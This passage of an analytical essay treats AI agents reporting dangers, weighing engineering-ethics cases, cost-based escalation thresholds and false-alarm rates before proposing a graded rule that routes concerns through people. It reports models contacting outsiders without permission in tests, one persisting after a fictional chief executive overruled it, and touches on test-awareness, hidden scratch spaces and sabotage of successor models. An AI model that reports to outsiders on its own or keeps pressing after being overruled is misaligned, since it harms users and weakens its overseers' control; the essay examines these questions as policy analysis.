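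A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, and an invented company with an obvious fraud in the first folder is a strong hint. Agrawal and colleagues found less sign that models recognized the test in their scenarios than in comparable earlier work, which is reassuring but does not rule out the problem. OpenAI tells its models to act as though the consequences are real even when they are probably in a simulation. Tests of a model that follows this rule are more informative, but testers need to know that the model follows it before they can rely on the results.

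Rare behavior is even harder to measure. Suppose a model contacts an outsider in 1 out of every 10,000 suspicious situations. The chance of seeing no reports in 500 test runs is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, so the model would very likely appear to obey the ban. If it then encountered a million such situations a year in actual use, it would send about 100 unauthorized reports. Testers couldn't estimate from the simulations how many of those reports would be about a real danger, because they decide in advance whether the simulated company is guilty.

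## Why the engineer's threshold is hard to turn into a rule for AI agents

Section II.1.a of the NSPE Code can leave "endanger life or property" undefined because trained engineers apply the phrase to one case at a time. A company that runs AI agents on thousands of jobs at once needs a more exact instruction, called an escalation rule, that specifies when an agent must pass a concern to someone beyond the user it is serving, and to whom. The simplest version compares the harm from a false report with the harm from a missed danger.

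### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the cost of reporting something safe, and M the cost of missing something dangerous. Reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and silence has an expected cost of p × M. Reporting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F/(F + M)

If M, the harm from an unreported hazard, is 100 times F, the harm from a false report, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent. An agent that is 98 percent sure a balcony is sound should then report it. In the overloaded sewers case, the Board looked for "a probable danger," which sounds more like 50 percent. The formula gives 50 percent only if a false report to the state does as much harm as a flood of sewage.

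The formula holds only if a report always prevents the harm. If officials act on only 1 in 10 true reports, a true report prevents only a tenth of M on average, and the threshold rises to F/(F + 0.1M), or about 9 percent. An engineer who knows the local building inspector can therefore justify a report on weaker evidence than an agent whose email goes to a general inbox.

### Ten million tasks a day

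Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents perform 10 million tasks a day and that 1 task in 100,000 involves a real danger. The agents flag 99 percent of the dangers and 0.1 percent of the safe tasks. Each day they raise 99 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is true, even though the agents judge 99.9 percent of all tasks correctly.

The share of flags that are true, 0.98 percent, is just below the 0.99 percent threshold, so the agents should not report, though small changes would reverse that answer.

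| Change to the figures | True flags a day | False flags a day | Share true | Threshold | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 10,000 | 0.98% | 0.99% | No, narrowly |
| Agents flag 0.05% of safe tasks | 99 | 5,000 | 1.94% | 0.99% | Yes |
| 1 task in 200,000 is dangerous | 50 | 10,000 | 0.49% | 0.99% | No |
| A missed danger is 200 times as bad as a false report | 99 | 10,000 | 0.98% | 0.50% | Yes |
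| Officials act on half of the true reports | 99 | 10,000 | 0.98% | 1.96% | No |

An engineer with the same error rates would give true warnings much more consistently, because people usually call an engineer when something already looks wrong. If 1 in 20 of the buildings an engineer visits is dangerous, out of 1,000 buildings the engineer would correctly flag 49 or 50 and wrongly flag about one, so around 98 percent of the warnings would be true.

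Developers do not know the real rate of danger precisely enough to settle the matter. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports the rate of an event that is very different from a failing column but about as rare as the hypothetical danger. About 0.002 percent of conversations, or 1 in 50,000, contained requests that violated the company's election rules. The analysis covered 250,000 conversations, so only about five contained such requests. An estimate based on so few cases could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to change the answer in the table.

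F also rises with the number of reports. One false report might take up a building official's morning, but 10,000 a day would make the 99 true ones hard to find. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) points to a system that already has this problem. US platforms must report child sexual abuse material to a national center, which passes the reports on to the police, and a 2024 study of the system documented poor reports and overloaded police.

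Sending the flags to the businesses that use the agents would divide the work of reviewing them. If 10,000 businesses share the 10 million tasks, one person at each would receive about one flag a day, and a true one about every hundred days. That is manageable, but after three months of false alarms the person may no longer be reading the flags carefully.

### What an engineer can find out

When the evidence of a hazard is weak, engineers can often gather more before they report it. The engineer who saw from the road that Jones had removed columns from the barn could go inside and look for a steel beam. An agent that has only the drawings can't do this. It could study photographs or live video, but somebody would have to point the camera at the right place.

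Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists a model's limited knowledge of its context among the main causes of unsafe behavior. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* gives an example of an agent that can fill this gap by itself. While monitoring work at an AI company, the agent notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test, with a note calling them unreliable. It checks the records and finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it files no report. The agent could check this because all the evidence was on the company's computers, whereas much of the evidence about a building's safety is hidden inside its walls.

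An engineer's license and experience also show roughly what the engineer is competent to judge. The Board relied on this when it told the MedTech engineer, who was not an expert on respirators, to ask more questions before threatening to call a regulator. An agent can write as fluently about respirator valves as about roof trusses, so a reader can't tell from the writing where its knowledge is weak.

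An engineer can also ask a colleague whether a crack looks serious, or remember that a particular owner is always late with repairs but does make them. A business could give an agent access to such colleagues, but the agent would need to know that they exist and have permission to contact them.

Following up is even harder for an agent whose task ends within the hour. In Case 97-13, the pavement inspector had to make sure the agency dealt with the bridge wall, which could take weeks. An agent can do that only if somebody gives it a lasting record of the problem and a date to check again.

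An engineer can also lose their license over a careless report, which discourages such reports and gives an official some reason to take a report seriously. Nobody can discipline an agent in the same way, so the consequences of a false report would have to fall on a person or a company. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that the law still has to settle who is liable for a wrongful report. They also ask whether the European Union's whistleblower protections extend to people who set up a machine to report for them.

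### Evidence that somebody else chose

An agent usually works from files that other people have selected. Suppose that half of the owners who receive an alarming inspection report repair the damage, and that 90 percent of those who repair it keep a record. If an agent searches an owner's complete files and finds no repair record, the chance that the damage is still there rises from 50 percent to about 91 percent. But if the user uploaded only the old inspection reports, the record would be missing whether or not the owner made the repair, so the chance is still 50 percent. The agent may be unable to tell whether it has the complete files.

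Somebody may also forge the evidence. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that people could use fabricated evidence to mislead report reviewers, or use a reporting channel to damage a colleague's career. A contractor could put a fake laboratory report into a rival's project folder for an agent to find. Slavkovik and colleagues would screen each report by checking that the allegation is coherent and that reliable evidence does not contradict it. This would stop clumsy forgeries, but a good one would pass unless somebody confirmed the report with the laboratory.

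Developers also stage evidence when they test their models. Under the cost formula, an agent's suspicion that it is being tested should not affect its decision to report. Neither a false report nor a missed danger harms anyone in a test, so the agent should consider only what follows if the case is real. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that it is in a test and puts the chance of danger at 2 percent if the case is real. It should compare the 2 percent with the threshold. If it first multiplied the 2 percent by the 5 percent chance that the case is real, it would get 0.1 percent and could ignore a danger it ought to report.

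Unlike a test, a forged file can lead to a report that harms a real contractor. The agent should therefore treat possible forgery as a reason for doubt but set aside the possibility of a test, even though the two can look the same in practice.

### Poor calibration and repeated errors

The threshold is useful only if the agent estimates very small probabilities accurately. Suppose an agent gives each of 200 hazards a 2 percent chance of being real, when the true figure is 0.5 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, it will report all of them when it should report none. Checking the agent's estimates is difficult even if someone investigates every case. On average, four of the hazards would be real at a rate of 2 percent and one at 0.5 percent, so finding two or three would leave the testers unsure which rate was right.

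*AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that agents might have less context and worse calibration than human employees, and could produce an enormous number of false alarms. It offers no measurements but calls for tests of how reliable agents' reports are. Those tests would need cases with known answers. A developer can write such cases, but real ones are harder to find, because nobody learns whether most warnings about buildings that remain standing were correct.

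Copies of a model may also make the same mistakes. Ten engineers who each have an independent 10 percent chance of missing a defect would all miss it about once in 10 billion times. Ten copies of one model looking at the same photograph might all miss it 10 percent of the time, so their agreement is little better evidence than one copy's opinion. Copies can also repeat false alarms. Some of the models tested with Petri tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy, and a widely used model with that fault could falsely report thousands of businesses in a morning. However, a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once, which is much faster than retraining a whole profession.

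### What agents might do better

An agent can read far more than an engineer has time for. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how security teams directed Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Claude also built dashboards from clinic records in Burkina Faso at the request of a team from the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

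In both examples, people requested the work and decided what to do with the results. The examples therefore support giving agents more to read, but they don't settle whether agents should contact outsiders. The same ability could have been valuable at Surfside, where nobody connected the warning signs until after the collapse. If residents had reported each problem to a maintenance system, an agent reading all the messages might have told the manager to call an engineer.

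Agents could also be more consistent than the Board, which contradicted itself about the roof in 03-3. So far this is only a possibility, because models' reporting in experiments varied a lot with their prompts and tools.

Fear of retaliation is another difference between engineers and AI agents. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, notes that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public does but may keep quiet because their employer could retaliate. The city engineer in the sewer case was put on probation, and Boilco fired its engineer for taking his concern to senior management. An agent has no salary or career to protect, but its developer has a business to protect and could train the agent to overlook wrongdoing by the developer's own customers.

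The 10,000 false flags can make it easy to overlook the harm of staying silent. Suppose users ignore 10 of the 99 true flags each day, and 1 in 100 of the ignored dangers kills someone. That is about 36 deaths a year that somebody outside might have prevented.

### Who should hear from an agent

Slavkovik and colleagues make the strongest case for letting agents report to outsiders. They argue that in some contexts an agent has a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organization that makes or deploys it. The agent would first tell the organization's compliance staff, then an independent auditor, and then a regulator. In urgent cases, it could skip the compliance staff. They oppose "random snitching," meaning emails to whatever authority or social media site an agent chooses. A disclosure outside the authorized channels would count as a breach of secrecy.

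The paper's text lets an agent go above the compliance staff if the danger is urgent or if the staff fail to act in time, but its formula for a proper report includes only urgency. Applied literally, the formula would make it a breach to report a slowly weakening dam to the auditor, even after the compliance staff had ignored the problem for a year, so the text is clearly the better guide.

The proposal also covers less than it seems to, because it reserves whistleblowing for wrongdoing by the organization behind the agent and treats disclosures about a user as a separate question of confidentiality. A homeowner who ignores an agent's warning about the roof is a user, so the steps of reporting to compliance staff, then an auditor, then a regulator would not apply. The researchers favor very strong privacy protection inside the home.

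*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for reporting channels inside AI companies. As agents take over more of the companies' research, employees may no longer see enough of the work to notice theft or broken safety rules. The essay leaves open whether there should also be outside channels. Internal channels can fail when a company's leaders are involved in the wrongdoing, but an outside report could reveal sensitive information, and unreliable reports could destroy trust in the arrangement.

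*AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI systems should sometimes act for the benefit of people other than the user, but it does not argue that agents should contact outsiders. One of its suggested rules is to "proactively flag large risks," much as a contractor might point out that a design could endanger the public. The paper would rank such behavior below human control and honesty in a model's priorities.

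Forethought also argues that people will find it harder to recognize a model that is working against them if models may act for society on their own judgment. Suppose an agent sends a company's confidential drawings to a stranger. This is plainly a serious fault if agents may never contact outsiders without permission, but if they may do so to protect the public, the company first has to find out whether the agent was trying to report a weak beam. This is a better argument for authorized channels than the worry about false alarms, because it would still apply to an agent with excellent judgment.

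The two proposals conflict over the agents that AI companies use for their own research. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that these agents make reports, whereas Forethought would remove the tendency to act for society's benefit from some of them, because they could sabotage the next generation of models. A narrow instruction to use a company hotline might satisfy both proposals. But *AIs as Whistleblowers* also proposes giving agents workspaces that suspected users can't see. Because an agent could use such a space for scheming, the essay would give the company's monitors access to it.

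Anthropic and OpenAI currently forbid their models to report to outsiders without permission. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports whistleblowing only in scenarios where an organization was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic calls the behavior unintended even though it was this selective. It advises against giving such models powerful tools together with material that a reasonable person could read as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. A folder of ignored inspection reports might well fit that description, so a cautious business could keep agents away from the files where they would be most likely to find a hazard.

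People at the companies can still report what a model's user has written. In September 2026, according to Cheon and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged messages in which a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Staff reviewed the messages and notified the authorities, who arrested her. Cheon and colleagues would allow such reports only for serious harm to life or physical safety, and only after a person has reviewed the case. They would normally require the harm to be imminent and the target identifiable, but would make an exception for concrete preparations and a confirmed intent to attack.

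These criteria suit threats of violence better than unsafe buildings. They exclude dangers to property, which II.1.a includes. A negligent owner has no intent to attack anyone, so the exception would not cover a roof that is likely to fall next winter.

### A graded rule

A workable rule for agents can borrow the Board's idea of matching the response to the danger. The agent first tells the user. If that doesn't resolve the problem, it declines or pauses any part of the task that would add to the danger. It then alerts a person whom the business has chosen in advance to receive such concerns. That person decides whether to tell anyone outside the business.

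Each step needs its own threshold, because a false alarm does more harm at each step than at the one before. The figures below are invented, with the harm from a missed danger set at 10,000.

| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user | 1 | 0.01% |
| Decline or pause | 20 | 0.2% |
| Alert the designated human | 100 | 1% |
| Report outside | 2,500 | 20% |

This order also reduces the number of false reports. In the same example, users receive 99 true flags and 10,000 false ones a day. If they fix 80 percent of the real dangers and explain away 95 percent of the false alarms, the designated humans receive about 20 real dangers and 500 false alarms, so almost 4 percent of their alerts are true. If those humans recognize 90 percent of the real dangers and dismiss 95 percent of the false alarms, they report 18 real dangers and 25 false alarms to officials. More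 than 40 percent of these reports are true, about twice the share that the threshold requires.

The improvement comes from people who know things the agent doesn't, such as whether the owner braced the column last week. It disappears if users lie or if the designated humans approve everything without reviewing it.

Testers would have to measure carefully whether an agent follows the rule. Agrawal and colleagues, as quoted by Slavkovik and colleagues, count a message to a company's own compliance team as whistleblowing if the user did not ask for it. By that definition, an agent that alerted its designated human as instructed would look disobedient.

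### Three of the Board's cases as tasks for an agent

In a version of Case 90-5, a law firm is defending a landlord against his tenants and asks an AI agent to summarize old inspection reports. The agent finds a recent note that a column is failing, a problem the tenants' suit does not mention. The agent tells the attorney, who replies that the note is confidential. The agent can refuse to write a summary that omits the column, but refusing would not protect the tenants, who will sleep in the building tonight, so it immediately alerts the designated human.

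The outcome then depends on who that person is. A partner at the law firm may give the same answer as the attorney. If the person is the engineer the firm hired as an expert witness, NSPE's ruling applies directly, and the engineer must make sure the tenants and the authorities know about the danger. A business that uses agents on building records should therefore choose a licensed engineer for this role who will answer within hours.

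The Board's opinion in 90-5 also cites Case 82-2, in which the engineer should have told only the client. The engineer inspected a house for a prospective buyer, found only minor problems, and sent a copy of the report to the real estate firm handling the sale. The client complained that this weakened their bargaining position, and the Board held that the engineer had acted unethically. An agent that copied its findings to everyone involved in a sale would make the same mistake. Under the graded rule, an agent would tell only the buyer about a loose handrail.

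Suppose the pavement inspector in Case 97-13 gives an agent his photographs and asks it to measure the potholes. One picture shows what may be an old defect in the bridge wall near the crash. The agent should tell him, even if it thinks the chance of a serious defect is only 1 in 1,000, because checking the picture would take him only a minute. It should describe the mark and its position without guessing what caused the officer's death.

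If the inspector then asks the agent to leave the wall out of the pavement report, it can comply, since NSPE found that omission ethical. But the agent should keep the observation in its records, just as the inspector had to keep his field notes unaltered. The follow-up is the difficult part. The agent could alert the designated human at VWX, the main consultant, and ask for a date by which someone will examine the wall. If nobody has done so by then, an outside report becomes a serious option.

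The earthquake bridge in Case 25-2 is easier for an agent to judge, because the evidence of danger is a mismatch between two documents. Suppose a state official asks an agent to publish the notice that the bridge is open. Engineer V's report recommends a weight limit, but the notice doesn't mention one. The agent can see this without a site visit, though it can't rule out that workers have already put up weight-limit signs.

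The agent should point out the missing limit to the official before publishing anything. If the official tells it to go ahead, pausing has its own risks. Holding back the notice may keep light relief trucks on a four-hour detour, and it won't stop heavy trucks if the bridge is already open. The agent could offer to publish a version that includes the limit, and alert the designated human at once, since an aftershock may come without warning. If that person is Engineer V, NSPE has already said that V must immediately notify whoever controls the traffic.

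### Where the graded rule fails

The human designated to receive an agent's report may be the source of the danger. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem with the company's leaders. A fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence, rejected the concern and told Claude to stop. Claude kept raising it, helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up, and coached her on how to blow the whistle. The lead researcher said the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

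Under the graded rule, Claude should have stopped once the person in charge had considered the evidence and decided. In Case 22-5, the Board likewise let the consultant stop after the state had approved the new water source. But the state was an independent authority, whereas a chief executive may gain from a launch. Designating a second person outside the management chain, such as an auditor, would let the agent report the concern without choosing the recipient itself. This would not help if the auditor depended on the same executive to renew its contract.

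Telling the user first can also give a wrongdoer time to hide the evidence. *AIs as Whistleblowers* gives the example of a safety engineer whose own monitoring agent detects the engineer stealing company data. An agent working for a dishonest landlord has the same problem if the landlord can delete the inspection report. The rule could let the agent go straight to the designated human when the user appears to be responsible, but the agent would then bypass the person most able to explain an innocent mistake. Keeping a copy of the evidence where the user can't delete it partly solves the problem without accusing anyone.

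Many users have no designated person to whom an agent could report a hazard. A homeowner who asks an agent about a sagging ceiling is both the user and the only person in charge. The developer's staff could fill the role, but only if users know that strangers may read their conversations. Cheon and colleagues found that, among six large US companies, only OpenAI states in its public documents that people decide whether to make a referral. None of the six publicly specifies which facts would lead to one.

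Finally, the designated human may not answer. An agent may detect a gas leak at three in the morning, when neither the tenant nor the building manager picks up the phone. The business could authorize the agent in advance to call emergency services if nobody replies within two minutes, but only for a short list of dangers such as gas, fire and carbon monoxide. The agent would then be following an instruction, so the call would break neither developer's ban. A cracked column would be a poor addition to the list, because firefighters can confirm a gas leak when they arrive but would need an engineer to judge whether the building is about to fall.
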